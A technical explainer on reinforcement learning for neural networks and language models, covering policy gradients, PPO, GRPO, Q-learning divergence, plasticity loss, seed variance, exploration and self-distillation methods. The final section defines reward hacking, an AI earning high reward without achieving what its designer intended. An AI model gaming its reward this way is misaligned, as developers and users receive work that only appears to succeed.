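∇J = E[(r(y) − b) ∇log π(y)]

Subtracting a baseline changes the individual samples but not their average, because a constant reward contributes nothing to the average, as shown above. The last column of the table uses the average reward, 3.67, as the baseline. Sampling action 1 now gives 1 − 3.67 = −2.67, so the learner makes that action less likely, and all three samples raise the logit of action 2. The variance falls from 15.7 to 6.7.

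Baselines matter even more if all the rewards are large. If the actions gave rewards of 101, 110 and 100, action 2 would still lead by the same margin, but the variance without a baseline would be about 7,200. Subtracting the average reward brings it back to 6.7. Sutton and Barto ran a similar test on a problem with ten actions whose average rewards lay around 4 instead of 0. The learner did much worse without a baseline, but the shift made no difference when it had one.

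The baseline may depend on the state, but not on the action. A natural choice is the value function V(s). For a car, 60 metres without help is a good result from the start of a sharp bend and a poor one on a straight road, and V(s) sets the standard for each. The difference between an action's value and the state's value is called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Actor–critic methods estimate the advantage after a single step, as r + γV(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the next state. The actor is the policy, and the critic is the value network that evaluates it. This estimate has less variance than a full return because it includes the randomness of only one step, and the algorithm can update before the episode ends. However, an error in the critic's value for s′ biases the estimate and therefore the policy updates, and taking more samples does not correct this bias.

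### Reusing data with PPO

Generating data takes a lot of resources, as Xiaomi's accounts show, so developers like to make several updates from each batch. This is routine in supervised learning because the labels stay correct however often the network trains on them. But a policy gradient is valid only for data from the current policy, and after one update the batch comes from an older policy.

Importance sampling can correct for this. The algorithm multiplies each advantage by the ratio

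w = π(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

where π_old is the version that generated the data. If an action's probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.15, then w is 1.5. But these ratios become unreliable as the two policies move apart, and a few very large ones can dominate an update.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2017, removes the incentive to move far. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, set out the kind of objective it uses for language models. For each token, the algorithm maximises

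min[wA, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A]

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model generated it. If its advantage is positive, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.12 and then stays flat, so the gradient is zero above 0.12. If the advantage is negative, the gradient is zero once the probability falls below 0.08.

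Taking the minimum allows the gradient to correct moves in the wrong direction. If a good token's probability has dropped to 0.07, wA is the smaller of the two terms, and its gradient still pushes the probability back up. In the first update on a batch, w is 1 everywhere, so the gradient is A∇log π, the ordinary policy gradient.

Clipping is not a hard limit, because all the tokens share the same weights and an update for one can push another's probability past 0.12. To limit the total drift, language model training often adds a KL penalty, as in the objective that DPO starts from.

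### Comparing responses within a group

PPO usually gets its advantages from a value network. For a large language model, that can mean training a second large network to predict whether a half-written answer will turn out right. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without it. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

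The group's mean reward is the baseline. Strictly, a baseline should not depend on the response it applies to, but this mean includes each response's own reward. Before the division, including it shrinks the average gradient, by an eighth in a group of eight, without changing its direction.

Hou and colleagues generated eight responses for each mathematics problem. If two are right and earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 2.65, so a rare success has more influence than a common one. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, including tokens in any mistaken steps on the way to a right answer.

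If all eight responses are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero. The model then learns nothing from the group, apart from the effect of any KL penalty, although generating it took as much compute as any other group. *Distill Where You Fail* proposes using guidance from a teacher model to recover a training signal from groups in which every response fails. With SFT, the model can learn from a correct demonstration even if it never solves the problem by itself.

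### Learning values instead

Value methods start from a different question: how much return will follow each action? If the network can predict that, choosing an action is easy. Q-learning updates its estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over all actions a′ in the next state. Suppose the current estimate for an action is 4. The agent takes it, receives a reward of 1, and arrives in a state where the best action has an estimated value of 5. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 4.15.

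The target assumes that the agent will take the best action next, whatever it actually does. This makes Q-learning off-policy, so it can learn from old data or another agent's data. Sutton and Barto show a side effect of this with an agent that crosses a grid beside a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, and it picks a random action 10% of the time to explore. Q-learning finds the shortest path, which runs along the edge, so the random actions sometimes send the agent over the cliff. Sarsa, a related on-policy algorithm, uses the agent's actual next action in the target. It learns a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward during training.

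Always choosing the action with the highest value can also work poorly when the best policy is random. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, an agent moves along a corridor of three identical-looking squares, and the left and right controls are reversed in the middle one. The agent does best by going right with a probability of about 0.59, which reaches the goal in 11.6 steps on average. With a value method that prefers the same direction in every square and takes 10% of its actions at random, the agent needs at least 44 steps on average. Policy gradient methods can learn the 0.59 probability directly.

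### Regression with targets of its own making

Q-learning is a form of temporal-difference learning, so its updates resemble supervised regression on pairs of inputs and targets, but its targets change during training. The 5.5 in the example above is mostly the network's own estimate of the next state's value, so it changes when the weights do, while NVIDIA's steering label of 0.02 came from a human driver and stayed fixed. Building targets from existing estimates is called bootstrapping.

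Changing the weights also changes the target. Ordinary gradient descent would account for this, but Q-learning treats the target as fixed. Sutton and Barto call such methods semi-gradient methods and point out that they are not true gradient descent, so the usual convergence guarantees do not apply.

The alternative is to wait until the episode ends and use the actual return as the target. This is proper regression, but it can use data poorly. Sutton and Barto give the example of eight short episodes. One starts in state A, moves to state B with no reward, and ends with no reward. The other seven start in B, and six of them end with a reward of 1. The value of B is therefore about 3/4. Regression on returns gives A a value of 0, with no error on the training data, because the only episode that visited A returned 0. Bootstrapping gives A a value of 3/4, because A led to B and B is worth 3/4.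 If the process is Markov, the bootstrapped estimate should be more accurate on new episodes, despite its larger error on the old ones.

### How values can diverge

Targets that depend on the network's own output can also grow without bound. Sutton and Barto show this with two states and a single weight w. The network's estimate is w for state 1 and 2w for state 2. The agent moves from state 1 to state 2 and receives no reward.

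Let w start at 10, with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1. The target for state 1 is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, so w rises by a tenth of the difference, to 10.98. But this also raises the estimate for state 2, to 21.96. The next target is 21.7, the error is larger than before, and w rises to 12.06. Every repetition multiplies w by

1 + α(2γ − 1) = 1.098

After 100 repetitions w is about 115,000, although the agent has never received a reward. A smaller step size only delays the growth.

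This happens because the algorithm keeps training on one transition. An agent that learned from its own complete episodes would also have to leave state 2, and finding no reward there would pull w back down. Three conditions together create the danger, and Sutton and Barto call them the deadly triad:

- function approximation, which lets a change for one state alter the estimate for another
- bootstrapping, which puts those estimates into the targets
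- off-policy training, which can leave out the transitions that would correct them

Instability is avoidable with any two of the three, and a lack of capacity is not always the cause. A well-known counterexample by Leemon Baird has seven states, rewards that are all zero, and eight weights that can represent the true values exactly, but the weights still grow without limit for any positive step size.

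Each of the three is hard to give up. Large problems need function approximation, and bootstrapping saves data and memory. Off-policy training is the easiest to drop, and PPO and GRPO mostly avoid it by learning from recent data. GRPO also doesn't bootstrap, because it has no value estimates, so it cannot diverge in this way, though its updates can still go wrong in other ways.

### The DQN remedy

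The deep Q-network (DQN), which DeepMind built to play Atari games, combined all three conditions and still learned. Its designers added two techniques to make the training more like supervised learning.

One was experience replay, in which the agent stores its transitions in a large memory and trains on random batches from it. Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, but gradient descent works best on varied examples. A random batch provides that variety by mixing moments from many games. Storing the transitions also lets the network use each moment several times.

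The other was a target network, a copy of the Q-network with frozen weights θ⁻. The loss is

L(θ) = E[(r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ))²]

The algorithm replaces the copy with the current weights only after many updates. Between replacements, the targets stay fixed and training is ordinary regression. Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* describes this as slowing down a moving target, and *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes it as a way to reduce oscillations in the value estimates.

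Neither the frozen copy nor replay removes the deadly triad. In the two-state example, a frozen copy with w = 10 gives a fixed target of 19.8, and w settles there. When the algorithm refreshes the copy, the target becomes 39.2, and w nearly doubles with each refresh. Replay makes the data more off-policy, since older versions of the policy generated much of what is in memory.

Confidence that DQN will not diverge therefore rests partly on experience rather than proof. In 2018, Sutton and Barto knew of no case in which Q-learning had diverged while the agent mostly chose the actions it estimated to be best, but they also knew of no theory that ruled it out. DQN's target also uses the highest estimated action value, which tends to be an overestimate. Later versions such as Double DQN reduced this bias.

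### Instability and lost plasticity

Value learning can still fail in modern systems. Researchers have paid particular attention to the loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. This differs from forgetting, where new training erases old skills. Loss of plasticity is a greater problem in reinforcement learning because the data and targets keep changing, whereas a supervised network can often train on one fixed data set.

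In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) measured plasticity directly. At intervals during training, they gave the network the extra task of matching its own outputs plus random offsets, and recorded what fraction of the error it removed in a fixed number of steps. Their agents used soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that trains a policy alongside Q-networks, to control three simulated bodies for a million steps. Random noise disturbed either the agents' observations or their actions.

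As one remedy, the researchers reset all the networks to random weights every 200,000 steps and let them learn again from the stored data. This improved the final scores on the two harder tasks but not on the easiest one. The overall advantage of resets grew as the observations became noisier, which fits the idea that noisy early data has a lasting effect on networks. This evidence is indirect, however, and on the humanoid task all the methods ended up level at the highest noise. In the most difficult settings, failure came mainly from diverging value estimates rather than a gradual loss of plasticity.

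Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated the two problems more sharply in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*. They made 612 training runs with SAC and a similar algorithm, using very wide value networks without the usual normalisation. An automatic guard stopped any run whose values or loss exploded. On a simulated cheetah, more than three quarters of the units in a layer of the value network became inactive, a common sign of lost plasticity, yet the agent kept improving and the guard stopped none of the runs. On a walking robot and a four-legged "ant", the values or loss exploded in many runs.

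Bu and colleagues found that how fast the value estimates grew up to step 15,000 of 80,000 helped predict which runs the guard would later stop. Given one run that would be stopped and one that would not, this measure correctly identified which was which 78% of the time for the walker and 98% for the ant. The share of inactive units did no better than chance. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, cut the number of stopped walker runs from 17 of 32 to none, but also lowered the typical return.

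These experiments were a deliberate stress test. With networks of ordinary size, values on the walker stayed bounded even with 16 updates per step, at least over 40,000 steps. Still, the experiments suggest that someone training a value network should watch the values before worrying about inactive units. The causes of lost plasticity are less settled. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives two causes from theory, one of which is weakening gradients, and reports more stable learning with a method that keeps the gradients at a suitable size.

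### The same settings, different results

Bu and colleagues repeated training runs for each body, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator. The guard stopped 31 of 64 walker runs and 11 of 32 ant runs. Someone who trained only one walker could have concluded that the method was stable or that it was broken, depending on the seed.

Supervised training also varies with the seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples, but the examples stay the same. In reinforcement learning, the seed also influences the first actions, which determine the first data, and those data shape the policy that collects the next batch. In the three-action example, a learner that happens to draw action 1 first becomes more likely to draw it again.

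Results for language models vary much less between training runs, in the experiments that report this variation. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained agents for machine learning tasks three times from the same fine-tuned model, rewarding only the outcome. They succeeded on 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% of tasks like those in training, a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage points. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found standard deviations in coding of about 0.5 points or less for models with 32 billion weights, and 0.7 to 1.0 for models with 7 billion. In *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026), three runs of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, averaged 84.5% over 14 benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 0.3.

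A likely reason is that all the runs in a comparison start from the same capable model, so an unlucky first batch does less damage than it would to a network with random weights. Because the runs share a starting model, the figures also leave out variation from earlier stages of training. Each figure comes from only three runs, too few to reveal an occasional collapse.

Even this small variation can mislead, because many reported improvements are also small. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning on language models, advises that one seed is not enough to establish a gain of 2 percentage points. The arithmetic supports this for noisier experiments. If each method's score has a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4, so two equally good methods would differ by 2 points or more about 16%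 of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.3, such a gap would almost never occur by chance. But a developer with one run of each method doesn't know how large the standard deviation is.

It is better to train both methods with the same several seeds and compare them pair by pair. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* compared its own method with DAPO this way and reported gains of 3.2, 3.7 and 2.5 points. With only three pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the average gain still runs from 1.6 to 4.7 points.

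## Getting enough information from trials

A policy gradient method learns from differences between rewards, so some attempts have to go better than others. On a hard task, that may never happen. Suppose an agent has to make 20 two-way choices in a row and earns a reward of 1 only if all 20 are right. There are 2²⁰ possible sequences, so an agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. Until its first success, every reward is 0 and the weights don't change. A supervised learner trained on the correct sequence is given all 20 answers from the start.

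The difficulty is partly exploration, because the agent has to come across a sequence of actions that works, and partly credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions caused a later reward. An attempt with 19 right choices and one wrong earns the same reward of 0 as an attempt with 20 wrong, so a failure doesn't show which choice to change. Supervised learning avoids both difficulties because each choice has a label.

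Running more trials doesn't always solve the exploration problem. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes how an agent can get stuck when a bad policy collects bad data and training on that data keeps the policy bad or makes it worse.

### Making success more likely

A designer can divide the task into stages, each with its own reward. If the 20 choices are split into four stages of five, a random agent completes a stage once in 32 attempts on average. It needs about 128 attempts to complete all four if it can start each stage where the last one ended. But the designer has to decide what counts as completing a stage, and a poor choice of intermediate reward can teach the wrong behaviour.

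A curriculum orders practice from easy to hard and does not require changing the reward. The agent might start just before the last choice, with the first 19 already made correctly. It then succeeds half the time, and because there are only two options, one attempt is enough to find the correct one. Next it starts one choice earlier, and so on back to the beginning. In principle, 20 attempts are enough. A neural network needs many more because each update changes it only a little, but the number no longer doubles with every extra choice. The designer must be able to start the agent close to success, which is often easy in a simulator, where a robot can begin with the key already in the lock, but often impossible on a live website.

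In competitive games, self-play provides a curriculum automatically by having the agent play against copies of itself. A beginner would lose every game if it faced only masters, but against its own copy it wins about half at any skill level, and the opponent improves along with it. Self-play doesn't help with the 20 choices, which involve no opponent.

A demonstration of all 20 choices removes the need to explore, and a partial one greatly reduces it. If the agent is given the first 15 choices, it finds the other five once in 32 attempts.

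Pretraining makes each choice more likely to be right. An agent that picks the correct option 90% of the time gets all 20 choices right in 12% of its attempts. In a GRPO group of eight, the chance of at least one success rises from about eight in a million to 65%. At 70% per choice, the agent succeeds only once in about 1,250 attempts, so success on long tasks depends heavily on the quality of the starting model.

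*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that language models mostly avoid the exploration problem this way. Ordinary text contains few examples of agents at work, so developers add mid-training, a further stage of next-token prediction on data that resembles the target tasks. This raises the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, before reinforcement learning starts, and leaves the model less to learn from rewards.

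### Which action earned the reward

Language models make far more than 20 choices. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, reports that a response to an easy mathematics problem has around 500 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on problems from the AIME, a difficult school competition. In one software repair set-up, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. GRPO doesn't distinguish between the tokens in a response, so if an agent makes a wrong tool call at turn 3 and acts sensibly from then on, dozens of good actions receive the same penalty as the bad one.

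Such crude credit can still work because good actions appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. Over many attempts, their effects add up while the rest tends to cancel out. But longer episodes make the gradient noisier because they have more actions to tell apart.

A more direct method is to go back to the moment before an action, try alternatives and compare the average results:

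credit for action a = E[R after a] − E[R after an alternative]

Both averages start from the same state. Suppose a model has written four steps of a proof. When it continues from there eight times, six continuations reach the right answer. When it continues eight times from the fifth step it originally wrote, only one does. The fifth step was probably a mistake, because it led to the right answer much less often than the steps the model would usually write at that point. The method takes a lot of computation, since a 20-step proof with eight continuations from each step requires 160 more partial responses.

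With agents, the developer often can't restore the earlier state. Feeding the same text back into the model doesn't unsend an email or bring back last week's version of a web page. Zhang proves that without restoring the state or making further assumptions, the developer may not even be able to tell from a log whether an action helped or hurt. For example, suppose an agent always succeeds, using tool A in half its episodes and tool B in the other half, depending on a hidden setting. If A works under both settings and B works only where the agent used it, A is the better tool on average. If instead B works under both and A works only where the agent used it, B is better, but the log is the same.

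A less resource-intensive approach is the process reward, which scores each intermediate step as well as the final result. The scores usually come from a process reward model, a separate network that judges steps of reasoning. Each trial then provides more feedback, but the developer has to train the extra network, and its scores are predictions that may be wrong. Of the 42 methods that Zhang examined in full, 32 were designed to cope with intermediate steps whose correctness was unavailable or could be judged only indirectly.

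### Counting the bits

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have both compared the two kinds of training by counting bits. One bit is the information you get from the result of a fair coin toss. More generally, learning that an event of probability p has happened provides log₂(1/p) bits, so less likely events are more informative.

Patel's comparison takes a model that gives the correct answer with probability p. A label reveals the answer, which provides

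log₂(1/p) bits

A pass/fail result provides, on average,

p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits

| Pass rate | Label | Pass/fail result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 bits | 0.00018 bits |
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits |

The first row roughly describes an untrained language model guessing the next token from a vocabulary of 100,000. It would almost always guess wrong, and a wrong guess gives little information because it rules out only one token. If we roughly assume that each tenfold improvement in pass rate takes the same compute, a model that improves from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2 uses nearly two thirds of its compute below a pass rate of 1%.

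On average, a label must provide at least as much information as a pass/fail result, because anyone who has the label can check whether the guess was right. So the apparent advantage for reinforcement learning in the last row can't be real.

The error is that the two formulas measure different things. The first gives the surprise of one particular outcome, in which the model's favoured answer turns out to be correct. The second is an average over success and failure. To compare like with like, the label needs an average too:

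average for a label = average for pass/fail + (1 − p) × average information about which other answer is right

The second term is never negative. It is zero when there are only two possible answers, because a failed guess reveals the correct one. In that case, the label and the pass/fail result each provide 0.47 bits at a pass rate of 90%. If the remaining 10% of the probability is instead spread evenly over ten other answers, the label provides 0.80 bits, while the pass/fail result still provides 0.47.

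The correction doesn't change the top row. If all 100,000 answers are equally likely, every label provides the same amount of information, so the average is also 16.6 bits. In the example with 20 choices, a correct sequence provides 20 bits, but a random attempt provides only about 0.00002 bits on average. With the curriculum that works backwards from the last choice, each attempt provides a full bit, so 20 attempts can be enough.

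### Ord's estimate and the reply

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord applied this kind of count to whole training runs. Identifying one token from a typical vocabulary takes about 16 bits. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits, and once pretraining is well under way, the model can use context to reduce it to about 3. As a check, Ord assumed that GPT-4 has about 10¹² weights and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. At roughly 30 bits per weight, this also gives about 3 bits of storage per training token.

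For reinforcement learning, Ord assumed an episode of more than 10,000 tokens with a pass/fail reward. This gives less than 1 bit per episode, or under 0.0001 bits per token. A long agent task might take a million tokens to give the same amount. Ord estimates that this reduces the information gained per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a model may not absorb all the information available in either kind of training. Rewards for partial success can carry more than one bit, though perhaps only a few useful ones. Bits also differ in value. The result of a task is nearly always relevant to that task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little. Ord guesses that the shortage of information will limit breadth, with models improving greatly on the tasks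 developers choose and less on everything else.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* puts more weight on the difference in value. Reinforcement learning can produce large gains in as few as ten updates, which seems impossible if information is so scarce. The essay offers the speculative explanation that the few bits are all about succeeding at the task, whereas most of the bits in next-token prediction are about details that don't affect success. The speed is also less surprising because a model already trained on trillions of tokens may need only a small adjustment. The essay accepts this, and says that learning a language from scratch by reward would take far too many bits.

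As further evidence, the essay notes that fine-tuning a model on its own successful responses usually works less well than a policy gradient, despite having a loss on every token. A simpler explanation is that failed attempts contribute nothing to this fine-tuning. For a single prompt, training on fresh successful responses moves the weights in the same average direction as REINFORCE with pass/fail rewards and no baseline. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen et al., 2026) found that training only on correct answers did worse than methods with a baseline, and gave the same explanation.

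### How small an update is enough

If rewards provide few bits, a model shouldn't need many adjustable numbers to store what it learns from them. Researchers have tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix W:

W′ = W + γBA

B and A are thin matrices and γ is a fixed scale. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. At rank 1, the smallest size, B is a single column and A is a single row, so together they contain 8,192 weights.

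In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B by policy gradient on mathematics problems. They avoided Qwen models, which had already been trained on data meant to improve their mathematics. Rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak performance as training all the weights. This is consistent with the small amount of information in the training signal, since about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provide at most 320,000 bits and the rank-1 addition has 3 million parameters. In supervised fine-tuning, low-rank LoRA fell behind full training once the data exceeded its capacity.

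The limit of about one bit per episode arises because the update multiplies ∇log π by the advantage. Once the model has written a response, ∇log π doesn't depend on the reward function, so only the advantage can carry information about the reward. An advantage that takes only a few values carries only a few bits, and it carries none if the policy never earns any reward. Thinking Machines notes that this limit may apply only to policy gradients. An agent that also learns to predict its observations could get much more information from each episode.

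Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method combines fixed random matrices and trains only the numbers that set how much of each to use. With 13 such numbers, totaling 26 bytes, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
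|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Morris and colleagues attribute the gap to how easily each type of training can separate useful information from the rest. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and high rewards correlate with features that lead to right answers but not with incidental ones, such as the choice of opening words. A single demonstration has no reward to separate the two, so supervised training has to fit both the solution method and its wording, which takes more capacity.

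Some of the 15-point gain from training 13 parameters may come from adapting to the prompt or the answer format. In the paper's other set of tests, which takes its starting scores from earlier work, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before any training and 91.8% after training 13 parameters. Llama models needed more trained parameters than Qwen models for similar gains, and Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. On six mathematics tests, most of them harder, training 196 parameters still achieved 87% of the improvement that came from training all 7.6 billion. The comparison with supervised training also doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of training on the model's own writing, because the supervised solutions came from outside the model.

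Twenty-six bytes are too few to store much mathematical knowledge, so most of the ability must have been in the model already. Whether reinforcement learning can also add abilities is a separate question.

### Returns to more compute

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, also by Ord, makes a claim separate from the bit count, about how quickly performance rises with compute. It compares two charts that OpenAI released with o1. One shows AIME scores rising with inference compute, the compute a model uses to answer. A hundredfold increase raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The other shows scores rising with the compute spent on reinforcement learning, where a hundredfold increase raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At half the slope, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much compute. OpenAI's chart for o3 shows a similar slope.

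This hardly mattered early on, because reinforcement learning used so little of the total training compute. Increasing its compute tenfold from 1% of the pretraining amount raises the total by about 9%. Once it equals pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded in November 2025 that cheap gains from scaling up reinforcement learning were nearly over, and that further progress would depend on models using more tokens per answer, which developers pay for with every use.

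Ord links the poor returns to the shortage of bits, but a constant shortage can't explain them. If every episode were 1,000 times less informative, the curve would shift along the compute axis without getting flatter. Longer responses could explain some of the poor returns. If responses lengthen in proportion to the number of episodes so far, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the episodes.

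Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) agrees that the gains come largely from longer outputs but doubts the figure of 10,000. The estimate relies on slopes read from a few points on charts from which OpenAI had removed the compute figures. Ord had found a version with relative figures, which confirms the scale but adds no data. A stronger objection is that the slope depends on the algorithm. In one study, a newer method improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, though with much less compute than o1 or o3 used.

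Epoch AI also argues that high inference costs don't last. It estimates the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Some of this decline may reflect small models that do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

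### Learning from error messages

A program that fails its tests usually produces more information than a score of 0. It may return an error message with a line number and the input that caused the crash, but GRPO discards these details. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), a method that uses this text.

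The model first attempts a problem as usual. The program then gives the same model the problem again, together with the error message or a successful attempt from the same group, if there is one. With this extra information, the model goes back over its original attempt and calculates new probabilities for each token. It doesn't write a new answer, so the extra step is cheap. The advantage of a token is

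A = log [π(token | problem, feedback, text so far) / π(token | problem, text so far)]

In one example, the task is to write a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n, and the model's code includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." If the model originally gave the faulty token a probability of 0.6 and gives it 0.1 after reading the feedback, the token's advantage is log(0.1/0.6) = −1.8. If a correct alternative rises from 0.2 to 0.7, its advantage is +1.3, even though the model never wrote it. Tokens that the feedback doesn't affect have advantages near zero. SDPO therefore assigns credit token by token without a separate process reward model.

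Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 competition problems from LiveCodeBench v6. Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the generated attempts. SDPO still beat GRPO when they removed the token-by-token credit by averaging the advantages over each response, so the feedback helped even without that credit. The method depends on the model's ability to identify its mistakes. It was only slightly better than GRPO on small Qwen3 models and worse on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights.

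Unlike GRPO, SDPO can also learn before the first success. When Hübotter and colleagues trained a model with SDPO on one very hard problem at a time, it needed a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to reach the same chance of finding a solution.

The main coding result has since failed a stricter test. In the original experiment, the model was trained on all the problems using half of each problem's test cases, then evaluated on the same problems using all the test cases. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) held out half the problems and trained three models for 200 steps, with four seeds each.

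| Model | SDPO, training problems with new test cases | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

The figures are changes in percentage points. SDPO learned to solve the problems it practised on but became no better at others. It led early on the practised problems, but on the two Qwen models GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps, whereas Hübotter and colleagues had stopped training at around 80.

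They had tested science questions and tool use on separate problems, and there Adhinarta and colleagues found that SDPO and GRPO scored similarly within the subject used for training. But SDPO lowered the average score on the other subjects after training on four of the five subjects, all except tool use. After training on chemistry, for example, that average fell by 16.6 points with SDPO and rose by 1.6 with GRPO.

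One likely cause is that a model that has seen the answer writes more confidently than one still working it out. A model trained to copy that confidence learns to use fewer words such as "wait" and "hmm", which often come before a correction. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that suppressing these words too much can damage mathematical reasoning even when all the training examples are correct. In *Rebellious Student* (2026), a base model's score fell to 0 within 20 steps of training on mathematics with SDPO.

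Adhinarta and colleagues also checked the direction of the updates. If the model with feedback were an ideal teacher, copying it would move the weights in the same direction as the policy gradient. On Qwen3 models, SDPO's gradients matched the policy gradient for new problems less closely than GRPO's did, and often pointed away from it.

A compromise is to use self-distillation only when rewards provide no information. *I-SDPO* (2026) relies on it while every attempt in a group fails and shifts to the reward once some succeed. It averaged 70.3% over four science subjects, 4.6 points above SDPO and 13.6 above GRPO. The experiments used one model and one benchmark, so they don't show whether the mixture avoids SDPO's losses elsewhere.

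### Learning from critiques

Song and colleagues use written critiques instead of error messages. The model answers a question, a second model criticises the answer, and the first model tries again. Critiques are available only during training, so the aim is to improve the first answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the whole exchange mostly improves the second answer, because the model learns to use critiques it won't have later.

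Their first method trains the model to produce the revised answer directly from the original question. Each revised answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the first answers. If a critique is so helpful that all eight revised answers are right, subtracting their own average would make every advantage zero. If only a quarter of the first answers were right, subtracting the first answers' average instead gives each revised answer an advantage of 0.75, so the model can learn from the correction. Unlike SDPO, the method checks every revised answer against the reward before training on it.

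The second method combines reinforcement learning with a supervised task, predicting the text of the critique. Failed attempts then provide a target for every token of the critique, even though none of those tokens is the answer. Song and colleagues argue that this helps most when success is rare, because reliably estimating even one component of the gradient from a pass/fail reward takes on the order of 1/p attempts, where p is the probability of success.

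| Test | Before training | GRPO | Learning from revised answers | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

Knights and Knaves is a logic puzzle about who is lying, and the model trained on puzzles of the same kind. For the two mathematics tests, it trained on a separate collection of problems, and the gains over GRPO were much smaller than on the puzzles. Critiques also helped with exploration. In some cases the model kept answering that every problem was impossible, until a critique led it to try something else.

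When Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with a sentence indicating only whether the answer was correct, the method based on revised answers did much worse, so the content of the critiques was important. However, the critic was a Qwen model with 235 billion weights and the learner a Llama model with 8 billion, so some of the improvement may come from knowledge transferred from the stronger model.

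## Writing a reward and checking what it pays for

Getting more information from each trial helps only if the reward measures the right thing. In most tasks the reward is a proxy, an easily measured substitute for a goal that is hard to measure. For example, passing tests is a proxy for working code, and high ratings are a proxy for helpful answers. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without achieving what the designer intended.

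### Why reward errors do more damage than most label errors

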